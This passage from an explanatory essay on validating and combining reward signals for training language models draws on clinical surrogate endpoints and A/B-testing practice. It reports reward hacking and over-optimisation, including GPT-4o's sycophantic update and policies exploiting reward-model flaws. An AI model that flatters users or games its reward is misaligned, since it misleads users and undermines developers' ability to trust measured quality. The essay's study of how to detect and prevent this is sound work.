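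OpenAI's automated evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The user test also relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so a policy trained to get a thumbs-up would probably do well on it, whatever else had changed.

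Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. The company had to weigh these doubts against the positive results from users, and it decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

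OpenAI is candid about the decision but gives no weights or reward scores. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The GPT-4o case is therefore much weaker evidence for the mechanism than the mathematics experiment, but it is stronger evidence that a careful company can test the parts separately, get good results and still release a worse model.

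### Checks on a finished policy

Reporting every component is the simplest remedy. The FDA wants researchers who use a composite endpoint to examine and report each component. In the LIFE trial, for example, the blood pressure drug losartan cut a composite of cardiovascular death, stroke and heart attack by 13% compared with an older drug. The separate figures show a 25% fall in strokes and no clear effect on the other two. But Ferreira-González and colleagues found complete figures for the components in only 68% of the trials they reviewed.

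A developer already has the separate scores, so reporting them takes almost no extra work, but interpreting them is harder. With more components, it is more likely that one will seem to change by chance. Estimates for rare events are also imprecise. In DREAM, for example, the figures for death are compatible with either a 45% reduction or a 49% increase.

A developer can also set a minimum level for each vital component. EMA has a similar requirement for drugs, that the clinically more important components should at least not get worse. In the mathematics experiment, requiring accuracy to stay at or above its starting level would have ruled out the policy trained with fixed weights and allowed the one trained with adjusted weights.

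Enforcing a minimum takes a lot of data. If accuracy starts at 56%, a developer needs about 19,000 separate problems for each policy to measure a change to within one percentage point. Testing both policies on the same problems reduces that number, but a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses is much harder to rule out. A strict minimum can also block a policy that is slightly worse in one respect and much better in every other. Whether missing the minimum should stop a release depends on what is at stake.

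Another approach is to rank the outcomes by importance, which heart researchers do with the win ratio. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in *The win ratio*, describe how it works for a trial whose outcomes are cardiovascular death and admission to hospital for heart failure:

1. Pair a patient on the new treatment with one on the old treatment. They can be matched by risk, or the researchers can use every possible pair.
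2. If it is known which patient died first, the other one wins.
3. If not, the patient who went into hospital first loses.
4. If that doesn't settle it either, the pair is tied.
5. Divide the new treatment's wins by its losses.

A developer could do the same with two policies' answers to each prompt, comparing them first on dangerous errors, then on correctness and last on style. A wrong answer could then never beat a correct one just by being neater.

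However, ranking doesn't prevent a common minor outcome from dominating the total. In DREAM, if death is ranked above diabetes and the timing of events is ignored, the win ratio is about 2.6 in favour of rosiglitazone. Few people died, so death decides only about 7% of the untied pairs, and diabetes decides the rest. If deaths had been twice as common on the drug as on placebo, the win ratio would still be about 2.2.

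Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, also criticise the method for ignoring ties. A treatment that wins 6% of pairs and loses 4% has a win ratio of 1.5, the same as one that wins 60% and loses 40%. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* reanalysed five heart trials and found that between 75% and 92% of pairs were tied. A developer who reports a win ratio should therefore also report the share of ties.

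When reward signals are ranked so that lower-ranked signals only break ties, the precision of the top-ranked signal matters. If it is a score with several decimal places, two answers will almost never tie, and the lower-ranked signals will have almost no influence. The developer has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, and that choice can change the result.

### Changes to the reward

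These checks can reject a bad policy, but by then the developer has already paid for the training run. A gate acts earlier, by paying the secondary rewards only when the response meets the main requirement. For the mathematics problems, it could be:

reward = accuracy × (1 + format + length)

| Response | Equal weights | Double weight on accuracy | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and neat | 3 | 3 | 3 |
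| Correct but messy | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong but neat | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and messy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training models on a small budget, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises gating a combined reward on correctness when a policy starts exploiting it.

A gate is the most direct fix for the failure in the mathematics experiment, but it gives the policy less to learn from. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. For a model that is right 8.5% of the time, like DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base before training, this would happen in about half of all groups of eight. The share would be higher if some problems were much harder than others. With equal weights, such a model would at least learn the required format.

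The gate also needs a reliable check of the main requirement, and for most open-ended questions that means an LLM judge. In AICET's test, judges caught less than a quarter of the incorrect feedback on students' programs. A gate that relied on such judges would give most wrong answers full reward, and training would then favour the kinds of wrong answer the judges accept.

Normalising each reward separately is a milder change. Ordinary GRPO adds up the rewards and then compares the totals within the group. GDPO, a variant from 2026, first puts each reward on a common scale within the group and then adds them up. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, write the two rules as:

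GRPO: push = normalised (accuracy + format + …)

GDPO: push = normalised accuracy + normalised format + …

GDPO then rescales the result across the whole training batch.

Consider a group with only two rewards, for accuracy and format. One response is correct but badly formatted, five are wrong but well formatted, and two are wrong and badly formatted. GRPO gives the correct response the same advantage as the five well-formatted ones, because each has a total reward of 1. GDPO, before its final rescaling, gives the correct response an advantage of +1.27 and the well-formatted ones +0.37, because correct answers are rarer than good formatting in this group.

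GDPO favours whatever is rare, even if it isn't what matters. In the early group from the mathematics example, the only neat response was wrong. GRPO reinforces it almost four times as strongly as a correct answer, and GDPO would do so more than eight times as strongly. Because GDPO normalises each signal separately, it also magnifies tiny differences in a signal that barely varies, so a developer can no longer tell from the weights how much influence each signal has.

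Results for GDPO are mixed. When Yuan and colleagues used it with fixed equal weights, accuracy after training was 52.54%, well above the 37.53% with GRPO but below the untrained model's 55.92%. Zhai and colleagues found smaller gains over GRPO. On writing database queries, GDPO led by 2.0 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. On following instructions, the difference was under 0.3 points with both models tested. In a chapter on the method, Verma calls it an idea that failed.

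These remedies all depend on someone scoring the outcome that matters. Better weights would not have revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o if no test measured it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its launch tests and plans to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It has also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. This gives more influence to testers who can say only that something feels wrong, and some of their objections will delay updates that were fine.

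## Whether several signals predict the outcome better than one

An extra signal may well help a developer predict how careful raters would judge a new policy, even though adding signals together can spoil a training reward, as it did in the mathematics runs with fixed weights.

Training can change the quality of answers in several ways, and each signal may detect only one of them. Running the code catches programs that fail, an LLM judge may flag a confusing explanation, and a user asking again may indicate that the answer missed the point. In the whooping cough trial, two antibody measurements wrongly predicted which vaccine would work better, probably because they covered only part of the immune response, and more measurements might have corrected the error.

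*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) puts the argument in terms of Prentice's independence condition. The more short-term measures a researcher includes, the more plausible it is that together they carry the treatment's whole effect. However, extra measures don't necessarily remove confounding, where something unmeasured affects both the short-term measures and the outcome. Keen users of a website may click more this week and stay longer, which makes clicks look more valuable than they are. A change that raises clicks could then drive people away despite a favourable forecast.

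### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine short-term measures using two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term measures but not the outcome. The other contains the short-term measures and the outcome but not the treatment, and from it the researcher learns a formula:

surrogate index = expected outcome, given the short-term measures and people's characteristics before treatment

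The researcher applies this formula to everyone in the experiment. The difference in the average index between the treated and control groups is the estimated effect on the outcome.

By analogy, suppose a developer has 5,000 responses that people have rated from 0 to 10, and the best-fitting formula is:

predicted rating = 2 + 0.6 × correctness grade + 0.2 × clarity grade

Suppose a new policy raises the average clarity grade by 1.5 and lowers the average correctness grade by 0.5. With weights of 0.2 for clarity and 0.6 for correctness, the predicted change in the human rating is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. Adding the two grades without weights would show a gain of 1 point. The weights come from what raters cared about, so nobody has to guess them.

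The method needs three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, treatment is as good as random once the researcher adjusts for people's characteristics. Randomisation guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: the short-term measures together meet Prentice's independence condition.
- Comparability: the relation between the measures and the outcome is the same in both sets of data.

Surrogacy can't be tested when neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. In Athey and colleagues' example, smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some kinds of unobserved confounding, but a developer would probably do better to collect ratings of the new policy.

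Comparability is the harder assumption for a developer, because training on the signals can change what a high score predicts. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, describe a similar problem at technology companies. A team might find that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60, and then send users a notification every 7 days. Engagement after 7 days would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement after 60 days in the same way.

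Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the formula from three others. Employment rates in the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the long-term data, an improvement that would otherwise require a sample about 2.4 times as large. Sigerson and colleagues warn that confidence intervals based on such standard errors can be too narrow, because they leave out error from wrong assumptions.

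### Early readings of the outcome itself

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a surrogate index on 1,098 test arms at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The index used 14 days of data to predict the effect on a 63-day average, and it led to the same statistical conclusion as the full data about 95% of the time. That agreement is less impressive because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the time.

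Of the changes the index favoured launching, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. The index favoured launching 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit at that point, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

Neither test shows that combining different kinds of signal predicts the outcome better than one good signal, because both indexes combined repeated readings of the outcome itself. Netflix's index used 14 daily readings, and the job-training index used six quarterly ones. In a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that a short-run version of the outcome is often hard to beat. The experts usually judged success by whether the short-run and long-run results led to the same decision, which is easier to achieve than an accurate forecast.

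The closest equivalent for a developer is a quicker version of the target judgment. If the outcome is a pharmacist's verdict after 15 minutes with reference books, the obvious benchmark is a pharmacist's verdict after two minutes. A combination of five automatic signals should predict the outcome better than the two-minute verdict does before anyone relies on it.

According to the workshop, however, early readings predict poorly when the outcome is a rare event, such as a travel booking, or when the change to the product is radical. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that choosing which customers to target based on their first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the existing practice, but it did find value in targeting with a surrogate index for 18-month revenue.

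### Several surrogates across many trials

The surrogate index takes its weights from individual people or responses. A meta-analysis can take them from whole trials, by adding a term for each surrogate to the trial-level line:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁ × (effect on surrogate 1) + λ₂ × (effect on surrogate 2) + remainder

In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) built models of this kind for multiple sclerosis, using the relapse rate and the number of active lesions on brain scans as surrogates for worsening disability. The models treat each measured effect as a true effect plus sampling error and estimate how the true effects vary together across trials.

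One version lets the effects on all three outcomes correlate in any way. Another assumes that some of them are independent once the others are known. For example, a drug's effect on lesions might matter for disability only through its effect on relapses. Counting lesions could still improve the forecast of the effect on disability, because a trial measures the effect on relapses with error and the lesion count gives more information about its true size.

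Bujkiewicz and colleagues test the models with a form of leave-one-out prediction that hides a trial's effect on disability but keeps its effects on both surrogates.

How much a second signal improves prediction depends on how much it overlaps with the first. Suppose the effects on each of two signals correlate at 0.7 with the effects on the outcome. Either signal alone then has a trial-level R² of 0.49. If the effects on the two signals correlate at 0.5 with each other, using both raises R² to 0.65. If they correlate at 0.9, R² rises only to 0.52.

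The model also needs more data with each added surrogate. The version with unrestricted correlations has 9 averages, variances and covariances to estimate with two surrogates, and 27 with five. A dozen training runs are too few to estimate 27 numbers reliably.

### Errors that signals share

Averaging works best when the signals make different mistakes. Suppose k signals each equal the true quality of a response plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two signals have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

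s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five signals and a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.68 × s². The typical size of an error falls by only about 18%, so the five signals are worth about one and a half independent ones. However many signals the developer adds, the error variance can't fall below 0.6 × s². The table shows it as a share of one signal's error variance:

| Correlation of errors | 2 signals | 5 signals | 20 signals | Lower limit |
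|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Adding a poor signal that makes different errors can therefore improve the combined score more than adding a good one that repeats existing errors. If a signal is averaged with an equally good one and their errors correlate at 0.9, the error variance falls by 5%. If the second signal has twice the error variance but its errors are independent, the error variance falls by 25% in a plain average, and by a third if the better signal gets twice the weight. A developer who already has two LLM judges would probably gain more from adding a rule check or user feedback than from adding a third judge.

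The natural way to measure r is to subtract the human rating from each signal and correlate the differences, but both differences then contain the rater's own noise. If that noise has the same variance as each signal's error, two signals with independent errors will appear to have an error correlation of 0.5. The developer can avoid this by having two people rate every response, then subtracting one person's ratings from one signal and the other person's ratings from the other signal. The covariance of these differences contains no rater noise unless the two raters make the same mistakes.

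The formula describes random errors on a fixed set of responses. Training makes shared errors matter more because it favours responses that all the signals overrate.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining them. In this invented example, the last column subtracts half the variance of the five scores from their mean:

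| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and ordinary | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploits one model's flaw | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Excellent but unusual | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Exploits a flaw that all five share | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the response that exploits one model above the sound response. The other two rules prevent this, but they also rank the excellent response below the ordinary one. None of the three rules in the table protects against a flaw that the models share.

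Taking the lowest score from several reward models has the same motive as judging a reward model by its weakest category, but the developer has to put the scores on a common scale first. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so one model may score everything 100 points higher than the others. That model would never have the lowest score, so it would have no influence on the result.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters and flipped 25% of its preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. When picking the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensemble did up to about 75% better on average than a single reward model. Averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimization, where the reward rises while true quality falls, but the two cautious rules did not. In PPO training, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent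 over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded more cautiously that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that their study found ensembles more effective when each member was pretrained from scratch with a different seed. This fits the formula for shared errors, since models built from the same pretrained model probably inherit many of the same mistakes.

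To save memory, Ahmed and colleagues instead gave one shared model three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as three separately fine-tuned reward models. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the separate models may already have been too similar for further sharing to matter.

Developers can reduce computation further by averaging the five models' internal parameters, or weights, into a single model. Only that model then has to score each response, but the developer can no longer see where the five would have disagreed.

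*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these options over four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses, a gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then trained the policy on the newest reward model alone, on the mean or minimum score from all the reward models so far, or on a reward model with averaged weights.

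The differences were small. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither the mean nor averaged weights clearly beat using the newest model alone. Training one reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds worked better. With reward models of 160 million parameters, the mean and the worst case improved most, and by the fourth round they came close to the model trained on pooled data.

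On this evidence, a developer might as well choose the cheapest rule and spend the savings on new preference data. But the reward models were tiny by current standards. All three studies also used a gold reward model in place of people, so they can't detect mistakes that the gold model and the ensemble share.

### Optimizing against every plausible reward

Five reward models are only a small sample of the rewards that would fit the available evidence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation r with the signal on the starting policy's behaviour. They prove that the true improvement is at least:

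r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the gain in the signal, and both G and the true improvement are in standard deviations under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy and is at least G².

Suppose r is 0.4 and training raises the signal by one standard deviation. If the policy changed only as much as that gain required, χ² is 1 and true quality improved by at least 0.4 standard deviations. At a χ² of about 1.19, no improvement is guaranteed. At 2, true quality could have fallen by half a standard deviation. A moderate correlation on the starting policy therefore guarantees very little once training has changed the policy more than the gain required.

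A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It trains the policy for the least favourable weights consistent with the correlation, and those weights show which feature the policy is neglecting. The variant would suit a combined reward, but it lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features the researchers had left out. They didn't try it on language models.

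The researchers tested the general method on a language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the signal and treating an 8-billion-parameter one as the truth. An ensemble like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used brought only a limited improvement over the starting policy. It also performed worse than the new method in the worst case, though the new method was built to optimise worst-case performance. The correlation r is unknown in practice, and the researchers chose it by trying several values.

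### Proxy metrics from past experiments

Technology companies have much more trial-level data than AI developers, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. Their "north star" is the outcome they ultimately care about, and a "proxy metric" is a fast stand-in for it.

At Google, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 experiments on a recommendation system to find the best weights for three metrics. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north star:

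proxy quality = correlation between the true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true effects)

A good proxy has to track the north star metric and change enough to be distinguished from noise. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric changed significantly. The proxy score rewards significant changes in the same direction as the north star's and penalises those in the opposite direction. The researchers fitted the weights on three quarters of the experiments at a time and tested them on the rest.

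| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Weighted combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |

The combination has a higher quality than Metric 2, the best single metric (0.302 against 0.258). Under the paper's model, the gain is small: the combination's measured effect has the same sign as the true effect on the north star in about 60% of experiments, compared with 58% for Metric 2. The combination compares more favourably with Metric 1, because it has a slightly better proxy score and is three times as sensitive.

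The best weights depend on the size of the experiment. Noise matters less in a large one, so metrics that are noisy but follow the north star closely get more weight. A developer who scores 10,000 responses per policy can therefore give more weight to a noisy signal than one who scores 200. The method also avoids giving high weights to two metrics that largely duplicate each other. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds all the combinations in which sensitivity can't rise without lowering agreement with the long-term outcome, rather than choosing one set of weights.

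*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) covers 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando and 69 candidate proxies for profit. The median experiment had 2.25 million customers in each group, yet only about 10% of the variation in the measured effects on profit was real. A few experiments with large effects also dominated the results, so for a typical candidate the 262 experiments counted as only about ten. By the same formula, the six training runs in the earlier worked example count as about 3.4.

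The candidates that tracked profit most closely from customer to customer within experiments also tended to track it most closely across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This suggests that agreement on single responses can help a developer with few runs to shortlist signals. But the pattern may not hold elsewhere. For example, clickbait can raise clicks and lower sales even if the people who click most also buy most.

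Provenzano also found that subtracting the noise shared by a proxy and the outcome can make a ranking of proxies worse, even though it makes the estimate of each proxy's relation to the outcome more accurate. Suppose the true relation is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B, and shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. A leads by 0.8 before the subtraction and by 0.2 after it. The uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so ranking the two as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments. In simulations based on the Zalando archive, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs in the right order, while a method that removed all the shared noise managed 64%. A developer who wants to know how well a signal predicts the outcome should still remove the shared noise.

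### Fitting the weights with few runs

When there are more signals than runs, many sets of weights fit the past results perfectly. Sigerson and colleagues therefore say that a company needs at least as many long-run experiments as the index has signals. Even that is far too few for a reliable forecast. If five signals are pure noise, fitting their weights gives an average R² of 0.45 with 12 runs and an R² of 1 with six.

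Adding useful signals can still make forecasts worse, because estimating their weights from a limited number of runs adds error. With 12 runs and roughly normally distributed gains, going from one signal to five makes forecasts worse unless the four new signals remove at least 44% of the variance that the first left unexplained. With 50 runs, they would need to remove only about 9%.

A developer can avoid this problem by fitting the weights on single responses, which are much more plentiful than runs. They could use several thousand rated responses from a few policies to find the weights that best predict which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. This produces a single index, so the developer needs the runs only to test whether gains on the index predict gains in human judgment. An equally weighted average of the signals, after putting them on a common scale, is a good benchmark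 because it has no weights to overfit.

The runs that test the index must play no part in building it, either in choosing the signals or in fitting their weights. If the developer picks the best of 20 signals using all 12 runs and then does a leave-one-out test, the test will be too favourable. Each time they leave out a run, they have to repeat the whole selection without it.

Separate runs still aren't enough if the scores and ratings in the test come from the same responses. Provenzano chose proxies on one set of experiments, then used them to make decisions in another set and measured how much the north star gained. The uncorrected method's gain was 0.249 when the decisions and the gains came from different customers, but it appeared to be 0.562 when they came from the same customers, because of the same kind of correlated errors as in the cancer screening simulations.

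A forecast can also include a small sample of the target outcome. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives weights for combining a proxy with the outcome, based on the quality of the proxy and the size of the experiment. Suppose the signals predict that a new policy will raise the win rate by 6 points, with a standard error of 3, while 300 human comparisons show a gain of 2 points, with a standard error of 2.9. If the two errors are independent, weighting each estimate by its precision gives an estimated gain of about 4 points, with a standard error of 2.1. With 1,200 comparisons, the signals would get only about a fifth of the weight.

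## Rechecking the signals on a new or more heavily trained model

The tests described so far all use policies the developer already has. The next policy will write differently, and if the developer trains it on the signal, it will move towards responses the signal overrates. The signal therefore needs rechecking on each new policy, ideally with far fewer human ratings than the first validation took.

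### Surrogates that hold for one class of drug

Medical researchers have this problem whenever a new class of drug appears. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, examined 35 trials in advanced colorectal cancer. For each of three classes of drug, they estimated how well effects on progression-free survival predicted effects on overall survival:

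| Drug class | Trials | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) |
| Drugs that block the growth of blood vessels | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) |
| Anti-EGFR antibodies | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) |

The slopes relate two log hazard ratios. At a slope of 0.32, a chemotherapy that halved the rate of progression would cut the death rate by about 20%. For anti-EGFR antibodies, the interval includes zero, so delaying progression may not predict longer survival. But the interval also includes the slopes of the other two classes, so nine trials can't show that the antibodies differ from those classes.

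The disease also matters. Bevacizumab is in the class with the steepest slope in this table, but in breast cancer it delayed progression without extending patients' lives.

When a new class has few trials, one model in the study borrows evidence from the older classes by assuming that the slopes of all three come from a common distribution. This raises the estimate for anti-EGFR antibodies to 0.27 and narrows the interval to −0.16 to 0.64. In simulations where one class differed from the others, however, this model gave biased results for that class. A second model, which estimates from the data how much to borrow, did better. A developer who applies an old calibration to a new policy is also borrowing evidence, and risks the same bias if the new policy differs from the earlier ones.

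### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan designed Causal Judge Evaluation to reuse an old calibration and test it on every new policy. With people as the raters, it works like this:

1. People rate a small sample of the starting policy's responses, and the judge scores them too.
2. The developer uses this sample to fit a formula that turns a judge's score into a predicted human rating.
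3. The new policy answers a large set of prompts. The judge scores the answers, and the formula converts the scores into predicted ratings.
4. People rate a small sample of the new policy's answers, and the developer checks whether the predictions are right on average.

The formula comes from isotonic regression, which requires only that the prediction never falls as the score rises. Suppose equal numbers of responses scored 6, 7 and 8, and their average human ratings were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The method pools the last two groups and predicts 0.65 for both. A more elaborate version also accounts for response length, because judges often favour long answers.

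The test in the last step uses residuals. A residual is a response's human rating minus its predicted rating, and for any policy:

true average rating − average predicted rating = average residual

If the average residual on the new policy is zero, the forecast for that policy is right on average. This requirement is much weaker than Prentice's independence condition, which has to hold at every score. It can also be tested, whereas the assumptions behind a surrogate index usually can't be.

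The test can fail even when the prompts stay the same. Two policies can answer identical questions in different styles, and a judge biased toward one style will overrate the policy that uses it. In one of the experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers to programming problems, with unit tests as the true outcome. The average residual was −0.065, so its predicted ratings were too high on average.

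### What the benchmark showed

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 as the reference rater and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. Five policies answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give unhelpful answers.

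The calibrated judge ordered 94% of policy pairs correctly, averaged over many sample sizes. With all the prompts and reference ratings for 5% of them, it ordered 99% correctly. But the uncalibrated judge ordered 91% correctly, and four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy, which should be easy to rank last.

Calibration made far more difference to the estimated quality of each policy. The 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true average in 50 repetitions. Thousands of scores made the intervals very narrow, but they were centred on the wrong value. Calibration alone didn't fix the intervals, because the calibration formula was fitted to a limited number of ratings. Landesberg and Narayan therefore refit it on thousands of resampled datasets and corrected the estimate by the average residual. The intervals then contained the true average about 95% of the time,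 excluding the unhelpful policy.

The three ordinary policies checked with the residual test passed, but the unhelpful one failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan still trusted the ranking in this case but refused to report a quality estimate for the unhelpful policy. When a policy fails, they advise collecting enough ratings to recalibrate the judge for it, or relying on ratings alone.

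These results are encouraging, but the failure was easy to catch. The five policies did not include one trained against the judge, the case a developer has most reason to worry about. The reference rater was also a model, from the same company as the judge, so the test would miss any mistakes the two share.

At a dollar per human rating, rating all five policies' answers would cost about $25,000. Rating 5% of one policy's answers would cost about $250, and four tests with 126 ratings each would add about $500.

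Landesberg and Narayan also tried to avoid generating new answers. They reused the starting policy's answers, giving more weight to those the new policy would be more likely to write. This ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. For every policy except the near-copy, only 19% to 49% of the starting policy's answers were typical of the policy under test, and reweighting can't supply answers the starting policy hardly ever wrote. The probabilities used to calculate the weights were also unreliable. A developer therefore needs fresh responses to recheck a signal.

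### When a real improvement fails the test

A new policy can fail the residual test because it is better than the old one. Suppose a check passes 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and half of the old policy's answers are good. Then 80% of its passing answers are good, and so are 20% of its failing ones. Now suppose a new policy raises the share of good answers to 70%, and the check is exactly as accurate as before. The pass rate rises to 62%, and the old calibration predicts:

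0.62 × 80% + 0.38 × 20% = 57.2%

The forecast is almost 13 points too low because the calibration reflects the old share of good answers, which training is supposed to change.

An older correction, which the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the check's error rates instead:

share of good answers = (pass rate − pass rate of bad answers) ÷ (pass rate of good answers − pass rate of bad answers)

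This gives (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 70%, the right answer. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on pairs of responses where the first response won about 51% of the time. When they calibrated on a sample in which it won only 30% of the time, their method's estimate was 0.14 too low, while the older correction was off by less than 0.01. But when the samples matched, the older correction's intervals were nine times as wide as their method's.

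Which method is safer depends on how training changed the policy's answers. If the policy replaced bad answers with ordinary good ones, the error rates should stay about the same. If it learned to write bad answers that pass the check, neither calibration remains valid. A developer who finds a positive average residual should read the answers before concluding that the signal no longer works.

### How many ratings the test needs

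The number of ratings depends on how much the residuals vary and on the smallest bias that would matter. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the formula is:

number of ratings = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of residuals ÷ bias)²

If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a bias of 0.05 takes 7.85 × (0.2/0.05)², or about 126 ratings. A bias of 0.1 takes 32 ratings, and a bias of 0.02 takes 785. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 ratings per policy, which at this standard deviation would detect biases of about 0.08 down to 0.04. Fewer than ten ratings would usually have been enough to catch the unhelpful policy.

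The right target depends on the comparison the developer wants to make. If the signal predicts that a new policy is better by 0.03, a test that can miss a bias of 0.05 is too weak to confirm the improvement. Testing several policies also raises the number of ratings needed, because each test needs a stricter significance level to keep false alarms rare. With four policies, as in the benchmark, each needs about 179 ratings instead of 126. The formula also assumes that the original calibration has no error.

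### Why a pass is weak evidence

With 126 ratings, the test will miss a bias of 0.05 one time in five. If the average residual is −0.03, the 95% interval runs from about −0.065 to 0.005, so the policy passes even though the judge may be overrating it by more than the developer was willing to accept.

A stricter rule passes a policy only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. An unbiased judge then needs about 169 ratings for an 80% chance of passing. A small sample makes a policy more likely to fail under this rule, so collecting too little data can't help it pass.

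Errors can also cancel out. If a judge overrates long answers by 0.1 and underrates short ones by 0.1, the average residual is zero when half of the policy's answers are long. If further training makes 80% of them long, the average residual becomes −0.06, even though the judge's errors on long and short answers haven't changed.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest looking for such errors by splitting the responses into ten groups by score and checking each group's average residual. With 126 ratings, each group would have about 13, and its average residual would have a margin of error of about 0.11. This check could reveal only large errors, so a developer who suspects a particular kind of response should collect extra ratings for it.

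Training also pushes scores above the range of the rated responses. Isotonic regression repeats its last prediction for every score above that range. If the highest-scoring rated response scored 8, it predicts the same rating for a response that scores 9.5. Landesberg and Narayan consider it a warning sign if more than 5% of scores fall outside the rated range. Checking this requires no new ratings, and a heavily trained policy will probably exceed the 5% threshold.

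### Reward overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation with a gold reward model, as the later studies of ensembles did. They optimised policies against other reward models and tracked the gold score as each policy moved away from its starting point.

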